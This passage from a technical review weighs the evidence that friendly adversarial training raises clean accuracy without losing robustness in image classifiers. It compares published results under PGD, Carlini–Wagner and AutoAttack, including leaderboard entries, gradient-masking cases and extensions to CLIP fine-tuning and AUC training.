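| TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 88.64 | 49.14 | – |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 89.94 ± 0.30 | 49.70 ± 0.65 | 49.35 ± 0.36 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60 ± 0.55 | 55.98 ± 0.21 | 54.29 ± 0.17 |
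| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39 ± 0.03 | 57.12 ± 0.23 | 54.36 ± 0.18 |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| FAT for MART | 8/255 | 86.40 ± 0.07 | 57.89 ± 0.14 | 52.28 ± 0.11 |
| FAT for MART | 16/255 | 84.39 ± 0.39 | 59.13 ± 0.18 | 52.85 ± 0.46 |

Compared with plain adversarial training, FAT gains two points of clean accuracy and loses no accuracy under either attack. The weakness of this comparison is its baseline, which is again the network of Mądry and colleagues, with figures copied from the DAT paper. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the same batch size, weight decay and initial learning rate for that network and for FAT, but different schedules: 200 epochs with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150 for the baseline, and 120 epochs with cuts at 60, 90 and 110 for FAT.

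Plain training can do much better than this baseline. The network with 86.07% clean accuracy and 56.10% under PGD-20 is 1.2 points less accurate than the copied baseline on clean images but more than ten points more accurate under attack. It also beats FAT with the 16/255 budget by six points under PGD-20, with 0.9 points less clean accuracy. Its figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test images, while FAT's come from the last epoch, so robust overfitting may account for much of the gap. FAT might improve just as much with the same treatment, but the published comparison can't show whether it would keep its lead over plain training.

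A straight line between the two TRADES networks gives a rough estimate of the TRADES trade-off curve. At 87.0% clean accuracy, the line gives 52.4% accuracy under PGD-20, while FAT with the 16/255 budget reaches only 49.86%. The true TRADES curve probably lies above the line, because it bends outward on a ResNet-18. The test attacks differ slightly, and TRADES again benefits from an early checkpoint. Still, these figures give no evidence that basic FAT offers a better trade-off than TRADES.

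The evidence is stronger for FAT for TRADES. With β = 6 and the usual training budget, it gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.6 under PGD-20. (A second table gives its clean accuracy as 86.38%, with the same standard deviation. That table uses a different starting point for the attacks, which can't affect clean accuracy, so one figure is probably an error.) On the straight line, TRADES would have 85.2% clean accuracy at FAT's robust accuracy, which leaves FAT a gain of 1.4 points. But the TRADES curve can be very flat at high β. On the ResNet-18, lowering β from 5 to 4 raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4. If the WideResNet's curve is equally flat near β = 6, most of FAT's gain disappears. Checking this would require WideResNet results for TRADES with β between 1 and 6, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

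With β = 1, FAT for TRADES is better on both measures, by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.6 points under PGD-20. This is the best single result for the claim because interpreting it doesn't require weighing clean accuracy against robustness. However, the PGD-20 lead is smaller than its standard deviation, and the table has no Carlini–Wagner result for the baseline.

The choice of checkpoint may even work against FAT. The TRADES group stopped training one epoch after cutting the learning rate, while FAT for TRADES trained for ten more, which gave it more time to overfit.

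For MART, the robustness comparison depends on the attack used for evaluation. With the usual training budget, FAT gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.35 points under PGD-20 and 1.4 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. With the 16/255 budget, FAT has higher clean and PGD-20 accuracy than MART but is 0.8 points lower under Carlini–Wagner. If robustness is measured by the lower of the two accuracies under attack, FAT gains clean accuracy and loses some robustness with either budget.

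### Why PGD-20 and Carlini–Wagner disagree

Both attacks in these tables run PGD, but on different losses. Write zᵢ and pᵢ for the score and probability of class i, y for the correct class and m for the best wrong class. The attacks follow these gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla (z_i - z_y), \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \nabla (z_m - z_y)$$

Cross-entropy pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability, while the Carlini–Wagner loss pushes it only towards the most likely wrong class. With two classes, the gradients of the two losses have the same signs, so the attacks are the same, but with more classes the gradients can point in opposite directions.

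Suppose a network shown a picture of a dog assigns 40% probability to dog, 24% to cat and 12% to each of three other classes. Brightening one pixel raises the cat's score relative to the dog's and lowers the other three classes' scores relative to the dog's by the same amount. The Carlini–Wagner attack brightens the pixel. PGD follows the cross-entropy gradient, in which the three other classes together outweigh the cat (0.36 against 0.24), so it darkens the pixel. This lowers the cat's score relative to the dog's, even though cat is the most likely mistake.

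Zhang and colleagues think this difference in direction explains why the accuracy of their large-budget ResNet-18s rose under PGD but fell under Carlini–Wagner. They say that a larger training budget exposes the network to more of the examples PGD can produce, but that these may not prepare it for Carlini–Wagner examples.

This explanation is plausible. If it is right, it undermines PGD-20 as a measure of equal robustness, because a higher score can mean that a network has adapted to the type of attack it trained on. The WideResNets show a milder version of the effect. In the table, doubling the training budget lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 to 2.3 points for basic FAT, FAT for MART and FAT for TRADES with β = 6. FAT for TRADES gains 1.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.07 under Carlini–Wagner. FAT for MART gains 1.2 and 0.6, and basic FAT gains 3.7 and 1.8.

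PGD-20 can also rank methods wrongly, by margins larger than the differences in FAT's tables. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, MART led TRADES by 2.2 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 2.0 under AutoAttack, with five training runs for each method. More PGD steps don't solve the problem. In 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the two methods on another WideResNet with three runs, and MART led by 1.3 points under 100-step PGD but trailed by 1.0 under AutoAttack.

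The error can be even larger when a network masks its gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that were identical except for the random seed. One network had 53.6% clean accuracy, 24.4% under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 55.9%, 28.7% and 10.4%. Judged by clean accuracy and PGD-10, the second network looks better, but it is only about half as accurate under AutoAttack.

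Low values of β made this failure more likely. With a batch size of 256, Li and colleagues found it in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. A trade-off curve measured with PGD can therefore overstate robustness at low β, where clean accuracy is high and FAT's gains matter most. The problem is less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, so these results don't show that the TRADES or FAT networks with β = 1 are affected.

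A tie under both PGD-20 and Carlini–Wagner is better evidence of equal robustness than a tie under either attack alone, but both attacks rely on gradients. Ma and colleagues found that, on the networks with the most imbalanced gradients, raising only the score of the highest-scoring wrong class worked better than using either the cross-entropy or the full Carlini–Wagner loss. Two models can therefore tie under both attacks and still differ in robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that FAT's stopping rule lowered accuracy under AutoAttack but changed it little under PGD-10.

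### What the repeated runs establish

Zhang and colleagues trained basic FAT five times and the FAT for TRADES and FAT for MART WideResNets three times each. With the usual training budget, the gains in clean accuracy over plain training, TRADES with β = 6, and MART are all at least three times the standard deviation across FAT's runs, so a lucky random seed doesn't explain them. FAT reliably produces networks with higher clean accuracy than these baselines and PGD-20 accuracy within 0.7 points of theirs.

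Some of the losses are also larger than the error bars can explain. FAT for TRADES with β = 6 trails by 0.63 points under PGD-20, three times its standard deviation, so its robustness is only roughly equal. FAT for MART trails under Carlini–Wagner by more than twelve times its standard deviation, which is too large a gap to call equal robustness.

The tables give no error bars for the baselines, so we don't know how much their results would vary with retraining. A standard deviation across seeds also doesn't account for differences in training settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. FAT's standard deviations are all below 0.7 points, so they make the comparison look far more certain than it is.

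Zhang and colleagues' experiment varying τ is better controlled than their main tables, because its plain-training baseline (τ = 10) had the same network, training schedule and number of runs as every other setting. It is therefore their best evidence that the stopping rule itself raises clean accuracy, although it covers only two smaller networks and gradient-based attacks.

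## Results under AutoAttack and common training settings

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed FAT, tested it only with gradient-based attacks and took their main baselines from other groups. AutoAttack addresses the reliance on gradient-based attacks, but the public leaderboard RobustBench runs it on finished networks that different groups trained in different ways. Its scores therefore show how robust a network is, but not which part of its training made it robust. Measuring the effect of FAT's stopping rule requires training networks with and without it under the same recipe, which at least two groups have done.

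### FAT's leaderboard entry

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026, in per cent. The test budget is 8/255, except for TRADES, where it is 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The numbers after "WideResNet" give the network's depth and width, so a 34-20 network is twice as wide as a 34-10.

| Training | WideResNet | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | 34-10 | 84.52 | 53.51 |
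| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Plain, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| Early-stopped attack (Sitawarin and colleagues) | 34-10 | 86.84 | 50.72 |
| Plain (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |

FAT has 0.4 points less clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.4 points more robust accuracy. This is the reverse of the promised gain, and a slightly higher β in TRADES might have had the same effect. The difference in test budgets slightly favours TRADES. When *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* trained TRADES five times for each budget, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. FAT's lead in robustness may therefore be closer to 0.8 points.

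The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues matches FAT's robustness and has 0.8 points more clean accuracy, but it is twice as wide. Like FAT, the entry from Sitawarin and colleagues was trained with attacks that stop early. It has 2.3 points more clean accuracy than FAT but 2.8 points less robust accuracy.

CAT and DAT have no entry. DAT's AutoAttack results come from re-tests by Ma and colleagues and by Sitawarin and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published any for CAT.

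### Which version of FAT the entry is

RobustBench identifies the entry only by the title of the FAT paper and the architecture, WideResNet-34-10. The architecture rules out basic FAT, which Zhang and colleagues trained on a WideResNet-32-10. Two of their 34-10 networks, FAT for TRADES and FAT for MART with a training budget of 16/255, each have a median clean accuracy of 84.39%, close to the entry's 84.52%.

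Robustness helps to distinguish FAT for TRADES from FAT for MART. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, FAT for TRADES had 54.36% accuracy and FAT for MART had 52.85%. AutoAttack is normally harder, so a network should score lower under it. The entry's AutoAttack score of 53.51% is below the first figure but above the second, so the entry is very probably FAT for TRADES, although the released code, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, doesn't identify the submitted model.

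If so, the leaderboard tests FAT in the setting where its claim to higher clean accuracy is weakest. FAT for TRADES had already lost its lead in clean accuracy over TRADES when the training budget was doubled. The versions with the highest clean accuracy, including FAT for TRADES with β = 1, are not on the leaderboard, so the entry can't confirm the promised gain or rule it out for those versions.

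The AutoAttack results show that the robustness of FAT for TRADES is real. Its accuracy fell from 57.12% under PGD-20 to 53.51% under AutoAttack, a drop of 3.6 points. TRADES fell by 3.5 points, from 56.61% to 53.08%, so PGD-20 overestimates the robustness of both networks by about the same amount.

### Related methods that lost much more

Other methods that train near the decision boundary did much worse under AutoAttack. Two examples are the maximum-margin (MMA) training of Ding and colleagues and sensible adversarial learning, which also keeps the training attack from going far past the boundary. Croce and Hein tested both on CIFAR-10 and reported the result of each attack in the ensemble. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with TRADES for comparison.

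| | MMA | Sensible | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.36 | 91.51 | 84.92 |
| Robust, as originally reported | 47.18 | 57.23 | 56.43 |
| APGD-CE | 50.12 | 56.64 | 55.28 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 41.74 | 35.93 | 53.10 |
| Targeted FAB | 42.47 | 35.41 | 53.45 |
| Square Attack | 55.53 | 61.30 | 59.43 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 41.44 | 34.22 | 53.08 |

In the originally reported results, sensible adversarial learning seemed to beat TRADES by almost seven points in clean accuracy and one point in robustness. Under AutoAttack, it is 19 points less robust than TRADES. MMA's low score is partly due to its narrower network, a WideResNet-28-4, but network size doesn't explain why the score is almost six points below the reported figure.

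The two attacks that target specific wrong classes reveal the problem, while the cross-entropy attack, APGD-CE, hardly does. When Croce and Hein ran APGD-DLR without a target, the MMA network had a robust accuracy of 50.26% and the sensible network 48.41%. Targeting each of nine wrong classes with the same attack lowered these figures by 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for TRADES. So for many images, the box contains a misclassified point that an attack finds only if it targets a particular wrong class.

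The results also lack one of the usual signs of gradient masking, which is a gradient-free attack doing better than PGD. The gradient-free Square Attack was the least effective of the four attacks on both networks. A developer who checked only for this sign would have found nothing wrong.

A third method uses the same measurement as FAT. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) comes largely from the researchers who proposed FAT. It counts the attack steps κ that an image needs before the network misclassifies it, up to a maximum of T. But it keeps the attack at full strength and uses the count to weight the image in the loss:

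$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(5(1 - 2\kappa/T)\big)\Big)$$

With T = 10, an image has a weight of almost 1 if the network misclassifies it from the start, and 0.5 if the network misclassifies it after five steps. If the network still classifies it correctly after all ten steps, its weight is below 0.0001, so the network almost stops learning from it.

Yang et al. (2023) retrained GAIRAT on a WideResNet-34-10. Compared with plain adversarial training, its accuracy was almost ten points higher under PGD-20 (67.27%) but almost eight points lower under AutoAttack (46.41%). They attribute the difference to gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 63.14% under an APGD attack, 55.19% under Square Attack and only 46.48% under APGD-DLR.

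These three cases show that PGD results can't establish whether the versions of FAT without a leaderboard entry, including basic FAT, have the same weakness. The cases don't show that FAT has it, and FAT's leaderboard entry is evidence that at least one version doesn't.

### FAT's stopping rule under one recipe

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* tested basic FAT on CIFAR-10 as one of many optional additions to plain adversarial training. It notes that, before FAT, the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition had stopped training attacks early.

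All networks trained for 110 epochs with the same optimizer and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate fell at epochs 100 and 105. Results are for the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. For FAT, τ started at 0 and rose by one at each of two chosen epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the difference from plain training in percentage points.

| Network | τ rises at epochs | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
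|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain training | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 70 | 86.52 (+4.00) | 52.65 (−0.93) | 46.60 (−1.91) |
| ResNet-18 | 40 and 100 | 86.56 (+4.04) | 53.22 (−0.36) | 46.04 (−2.47) |
| ResNet-18 | 60 and 100 | 85.67 (+3.15) | 52.90 (−0.68) | 45.96 (−2.55) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Plain training | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 40 and 70 | 88.29 (+2.22) | 56.06 (−0.54) | 50.19 (−2.00) |
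| WideResNet-34-10 | 40 and 100 | 88.25 (+2.18) | 55.49 (−1.11) | 49.44 (−2.75) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 60 and 100 | 88.81 (+2.74) | 56.41 (−0.19) | 49.81 (−2.38) |

The stopping rule raises clean accuracy by about two to four points. Under PGD-10, it seems to barely reduce robust accuracy. The WideResNet in the last row, for example, gains 2.7 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, every FAT network loses between 1.9 and 2.8 points of robust accuracy. Each configuration seems to come from a single run, but the retrained TRADES networks varied by only 0.1 to 0.24 points under AutoAttack, so losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

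In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fixed values of τ, robust accuracy levelled off under gradient-based attacks. But in this section's results, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is one to two points wider with FAT than with plain training, so PGD may fail to measure some of the robustness that longer training attacks provide.

The schedule that raised τ at epochs 40 and 70 lost the least AutoAttack accuracy on both networks. It kept τ at 2 for 40 epochs, while the other two did so only for the last ten. The differences between schedules are small, but they suggest that the rule reduces robustness less when the network trains for more epochs on the longer attacks.

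Whether FAT's tradeoff is a good one depends on what else would raise clean accuracy. On the WideResNet, FAT lost between 0.9 and 1.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for each point of clean accuracy it gained. That loss isn't unusually high by the curve that Suzuki and colleagues fitted to published models. But a simpler change, using stored batch-normalization averages while generating training attacks, gave the plain WideResNet 87.38% clean accuracy and 51.93% under AutoAttack. This achieved more than half of the clean gain from FAT's first schedule, with about an eighth of the loss in robustness.

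Comparing the methods at equal robustness would also require training plain networks with smaller budgets until one fell to about 50% under AutoAttack. If that network's clean accuracy were below 88%, FAT would have the better trade-off. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* doesn't include such networks. Its results refute the claim that basic FAT raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness, but they don't show whether FAT loses less robustness than other methods for the same gain in clean accuracy.

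### Raising the budget in the first epochs

The same experiments tested a simple version of the idea behind CAT and DAT by raising the attack budget linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. In a separate test, the learning rate rose from zero over the same periods while the attack stayed at full strength. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

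| What rises | Over epochs | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 82.52 / 48.51 | 86.07 / 52.19 |
| Budget | 10 | 82.64 / 48.44 | 86.66 / 51.88 |
| Budget | 15 | 82.75 / 48.17 | 86.43 / 52.06 |
| Budget | 20 | 82.78 / 48.48 | 86.73 / 51.70 |
| Learning rate | 10 | 82.45 / 48.26 | 86.35 / 51.96 |
| Learning rate | 15 | 82.64 / 48.12 | 86.63 / 52.13 |
| Learning rate | 20 | 82.31 / 48.37 | 86.41 / 51.75 |

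In all six runs with a rising budget, clean accuracy rose slightly and AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly. This may not be a real trade-off, because the three runs on each network share one baseline, and a slightly unusual baseline run would shift all three comparisons in the same direction. A rising learning rate produced changes of similar size on the WideResNet without weakening the attack. The simplest interpretation is that starting with a weak attack for this long has almost no effect.

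This agrees with the other evidence that weak early attacks matter little at the usual budget, as long as the comparison uses good checkpoints. A longer schedule might still have an effect. The slowest version here reached full strength after 18% of training, while DAT's threshold on CIFAR-10 reaches zero only after 83%, and the linear schedule that helped a VGG network raised the budget for half of training.

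### Early stopping with TRADES and ARoW

FAT looks better when combined with losses that also train on clean images. Yang and colleagues proposed such a loss, called ARoW, and tested FAT's stopping rule with both ARoW and TRADES. ARoW changes how much each image contributes to the TRADES penalty:

$$\mathrm{CE}_\alpha(f(x), y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(\tilde{x})\big)$$

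The symbols are the same as in the MART loss, except that CE_α is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. The last factor gives the most weight to images whose correct class has low probability after the attack. MART computes a similar factor from the clean image. Raising λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, as raising β does in TRADES.

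For the versions with FAT, the attack on each image stopped two steps after the first misclassification, so τ was 2 throughout instead of following the hand-set schedule that Zhang and colleagues used. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| TRADES with FAT | 82.96 | 52.76 | 49.83 |
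| ARoW, λ = 2.5 | 85.30 | 53.80 | 49.66 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW, λ = 4 | 83.73 | 54.20 | 50.55 |
| ARoW, λ = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |
| ARoW with FAT | 86.21 | 53.37 | 50.07 |

With TRADES, FAT adds 0.55 points of clean accuracy, about five times the standard error of the difference across three runs. The 0.2-point rise under AutoAttack is well within the error, so these runs show no measurable change in robustness. This is consistent with FAT's promise of higher clean accuracy without loss of robustness, but the gain is only a third of the 1.7 points that Zhang and colleagues measured on a WideResNet with the usual training budget. A modest change in β might produce a gain this small.

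The result for ARoW is more impressive because the baseline was measured at several values of λ instead of one. ARoW alone needs λ = 3 to match the 50.07% AutoAttack accuracy of ARoW with FAT, and its clean accuracy is then 84.65%. ARoW with FAT reaches 86.21%, which is 1.6 points higher. At λ = 2.5, ARoW alone is slightly less robust than ARoW with FAT, and its clean accuracy is still 0.9 points lower. Changing the amount of label smoothing, α, doesn't close the gap either, as eight settings at λ = 3 gave clean accuracies between 83.5% and 84.7%.

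This is the best independent evidence for FAT under AutoAttack, but Yang and colleagues don't give the value of λ for ARoW with FAT, and their curve has no error bars. They also averaged the network's weights over time in many of their CIFAR-10 experiments, but don't say whether they did so with FAT. On a WideResNet, weight averaging raised ARoW's AutoAttack accuracy from 52.95% to 55.21% and left its clean accuracy unchanged. It could explain the result if they used it only with FAT, while FAT's true gain would be larger if they used it only for the baselines.

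Early stopping may suit these losses because the clean term still trains the network on every unmodified image, even when the attack is cut short. In ARoW, early stopping also limits the penalty in two ways, since a shorter attack usually leaves both a smaller divergence and a smaller weight on it. Nobody has tested either explanation. Basic FAT was less robust on the same type of network, reaching 86.5% clean accuracy but only 46.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.1% for ARoW with FAT.

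A method can also raise clean accuracy without shortening the attack. ARoW by itself did so on the WideResNet-34-10, where Yang and colleagues measured 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is based on a premise similar to FAT's, that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far from the data. It keeps the full attack but adds a "helper" image with twice the perturbation. The network learns to give this image the label that an ordinarily trained network gives to the attacked image, which stops the boundary from moving too far out. HAT also beat TRADES on both measures, with 86.98% clean accuracy and 54.63% under AutoAttack.

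### How much better the baselines became

Older methods with better settings have since overtaken FAT's leaderboard entry. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* retrained TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of the original 0.0002. Over five runs, clean accuracy averaged 85.49% and AutoAttack accuracy averaged 53.94% at a budget of 8/255. These averages are 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than FAT's results, with the same architecture and a full-strength training attack.

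Plain adversarial training can do even better. With weight averaging, Yang and colleagues reached 87.02% clean accuracy and 53.98% under AutoAttack on the same architecture, 2.5 and 0.5 points above FAT's entry. Without weight averaging, they reached 86.88% and 51.35%, still slightly above the entry of Sitawarin and colleagues on both measures. Yang and colleagues chose their checkpoints on the test images, which may inflate their results a little.

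FAT would probably benefit from better settings too. Zhang and colleagues trained their WideResNets with a weight decay of 0.0002. In plain adversarial training, changing only this value to 0.0005 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.72% to 52.19% and barely changed clean accuracy. FAT's place on the leaderboard therefore reflects its training settings at least as much as its stopping rule, so the comparison with newer baselines doesn't show that FAT is worse than plain training.

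Results can differ even when the training settings appear identical. Retrained with the original weight decay and way of generating attacks, the TRADES network scored 51.85% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. The TRADES group's released network scores 53.08% at the same budget. This unexplained difference of 1.2 points is nearly three times the 0.4 points that separate FAT and TRADES on the leaderboard.

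### What the leaders changed

The top RobustBench results are now far higher than all of these, mainly because of more training images and larger networks. The table compares some of the leading entries with FAT. Synthetic images come from a generative model.

| Additional training images | WideResNet | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million synthetic | 94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 50 million synthetic | 70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
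| 20 million synthetic | 28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| None, but stronger data augmentation | 34-10 | 88.71 | 57.81 |
| None (FAT) | 34-10 | 84.52 | 53.51 |

The third network is as wide as FAT's and has fewer layers, but it is almost eight points more accurate on clean images and almost 14 points more accurate under attack. Size therefore can't explain its lead, and the additional images are the most obvious cause. They may help so much by reducing robust overfitting, since a network that sees 20 million different images has less opportunity to memorise any of them. Even without additional images, data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the original images, made a network with FAT's architecture about four points more accurate both on clean images and under attack (fourth row).

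AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as the second-ranked entry shows. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the top-ranked network raises AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that replaces this operation with an approximation when computing gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, so the apparent gain disappears. CAT has not yet been given a test of this kind.

Two RobustBench entries exceed the 94.78% clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained network, which has no robustness. Both combine a robust network with a second one, and they reach 95.19% and 95.23% clean accuracy with best known robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. Since they use additional data and more than one network, they don't show that a single network can avoid the trade-off on the standard training images. They come closer than FAT to robustness without a loss of clean accuracy, but by adding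 a second network instead of weakening the training attack.

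## The same schedules in vision-language models and other tasks

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where training with full-strength attacks already works at the usual budget. Researchers have since tried strength schedules and friendly examples on pretrained models, unbalanced data and text. A schedule may help more in these settings if full-strength attacks keep a model from learning.

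### Fine-tuning CLIP with four images per class

CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It classifies an image by finding the class description, such as "a photo of a beagle", whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts such a model to a new dataset efficiently by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them, built from pairs of thin matrices.

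In *DAC-LoRA*, Ved Umrajkar combined LoRA with DAT's schedule, lowering the FOSC threshold linearly from 0.1 to zero. Convergence means the same as in DAT. The model misclassifies an image when a wrong description matches it best. The loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty on the difference between the clean and attacked embeddings.

This schedule and DAT's start from similar points, even though the starting threshold is 0.1 here and 0.5 in DAT, because FOSC shrinks with the budget. At the training budget of 2/255 in the main comparison, an unmodified image scores 0.1 when the absolute values of its gradient entries add up to about 13. The corresponding sum for DAT on CIFAR-10 is 16.

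Umrajkar trained on four images per class from each of four datasets: Caltech101 (objects), DTD (textures), Oxford Pets (breeds) and UCF101 (human actions). One baseline used no attack and another used PGD at constant strength. Umrajkar tested only against PGD-20, not AutoAttack.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) provides a second comparison with AdvCLIP-LoRA, a method that also trains CLIP with LoRA but keeps the attack's budget and number of steps constant. It adds the same perturbation to every image in a batch and keeps improving it from batch to batch. The table shows clean accuracy and then PGD-20 accuracy, in per cent, for the same version of CLIP. The AdvCLIP-LoRA figures are for ten attack steps per training step.

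| Dataset | No attack | Constant PGD | DAC-LoRA | AdvCLIP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.16 / 29.19 | 82.60 / 61.01 | 94.20 / 72.86 | 95.03 / 89.36 |
| DTD | 63.73 / 6.68 | 37.59 / 19.50 | 55.20 / 31.44 | 59.60 / 44.48 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.99 / 10.08 | 4.80 / 3.24 | 81.98 / 44.45 | 91.22 / 82.02 |
| UCF101 | 80.44 / 4.00 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 71.85 / 37.75 | 76.60 / 58.53 |

With constant PGD, the model learned almost nothing on Oxford Pets and UCF101. Its 1.14% accuracy on UCF101 is about chance for 101 actions. With DAC-LoRA, it learned all four tasks. Even on Caltech101, where training with constant PGD did not collapse, DAC-LoRA scored almost 12 points higher on both measures. These gains are far larger than any on CIFAR-10. They also fit the results of Ngnawé and colleagues, whose schedule let pretrained networks learn when a fixed budget had prevented it.

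AdvCLIP-LoRA shows, however, that training at constant strength doesn't have to collapse. It beats DAC-LoRA on both measures on every dataset. The comparison isn't controlled, because the losses and training settings differ, and one perturbation shared by a whole batch is probably easier to resist than one fitted to each image. Still, the constant-PGD baseline may have failed for a reason other than its constant strength. Umrajkar doesn't give that baseline's training budget or say whether its loss included the embedding penalty. A fair control would keep everything in DAC-LoRA the same but set the threshold to zero from the start.

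The test budget is also uncertain. Umrajkar describes the main test as using 8/255, but a second table lists the same DAC-LoRA results under 2/255 and gives lower ones for 8/255, such as 27.45% on Oxford Pets instead of 44.45%. The smaller budget is more likely, because seven of the eight figures for training without an attack match, to two decimals, those that Ghiasvand and colleagues report for a PGD budget of 2. The exception is clean accuracy on Oxford Pets, which *DAC-LoRA* lists as 80.99% and Ghiasvand and colleagues list as 89.99%. The 80.99% is probably a misprint, since Ghiasvand and colleagues report about 92% with either one or 16 images per class. DAC-LoRA appears to gain a point of clean accuracy on this dataset when compared with 80.99%, but loses eight points when compared with 89.99%.

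This evidence is weaker than the evidence on CIFAR-10, despite the larger gains. DAT also led plain training under PGD, but that lead disappeared under AutoAttack. Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack either, so their high robust accuracies still need to be tested with it.

Their results do suggest that a schedule might help when the model has very little data, because a stronger attack seems to do the most damage there. With one image per class, raising the number of attack steps from one to ten lowered clean accuracy from 90.02% to 66.37% on Oxford Pets and from 66.44% to 45.33% on UCF101. With four images per class, the same change left clean accuracy at about 91% on Oxford Pets and raised it from 74.42% to 76.60% on UCF101. Training also lasted longer with more images per class, which may explain part of the difference. DAC-LoRA's experiments used four or 16 images per class,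 so they did not cover the one-image case.

### Ranking images when one class is rare

If nine images in ten are negative, a classifier that always answers "negative" is 90% accurate but never detects a positive. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *AdAUC*, therefore trained for the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An attack can reduce accuracy without lowering AUC. In one of their illustrations, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762.

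Attacking AUC directly is expensive, because the loss on each positive image depends on the scores of all the negative ones. With a squared loss, Hou and colleagues could replace these comparisons with three learned numbers. Two of them, a and b, track the average scores of positive and negative images, and the third, α, tracks b − a. If h is the network's score for an image and p is the share of positive images, the losses on a positive and a negative image are

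$$g_{+} = (1-p)\big[(h-a)^2 - 2(1+\alpha)h\big] - p(1-p)\alpha^2$$

$$g_{-} = p\big[(h-b)^2 + 2(1+\alpha)h\big] - p(1-p)\alpha^2$$

PGD can now attack each image separately, and DAT applies its falling threshold to the FOSC of the new ranking loss. The FOSC therefore measures how close the attack is to converging on that loss, whether or not the predicted label has changed.

DAT's convergence theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave. Hou and colleagues try to meet this assumption by subtracting a large enough multiple of the image's squared norm from the loss, but this also rewards the attacker for shrinking pixel values instead of disturbing the ranking. Like DAT's theorem, their bound does not justify starting with weak attacks.

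Hou and colleagues turned three standard datasets into two-class problems with about one positive image for every nine negative ones. To test the schedule, they trained a WideResNet on each dataset using the same loss with and without FOSC. The table shows AUC without the schedule and then with it.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.735 → 0.753 | 0.422 → 0.528 | 0.393 → 0.528 | 0.436 → 0.529 |
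| CIFAR-100 | 0.630 → 0.631 | 0.299 → 0.407 | 0.276 → 0.397 | 0.310 → 0.412 |
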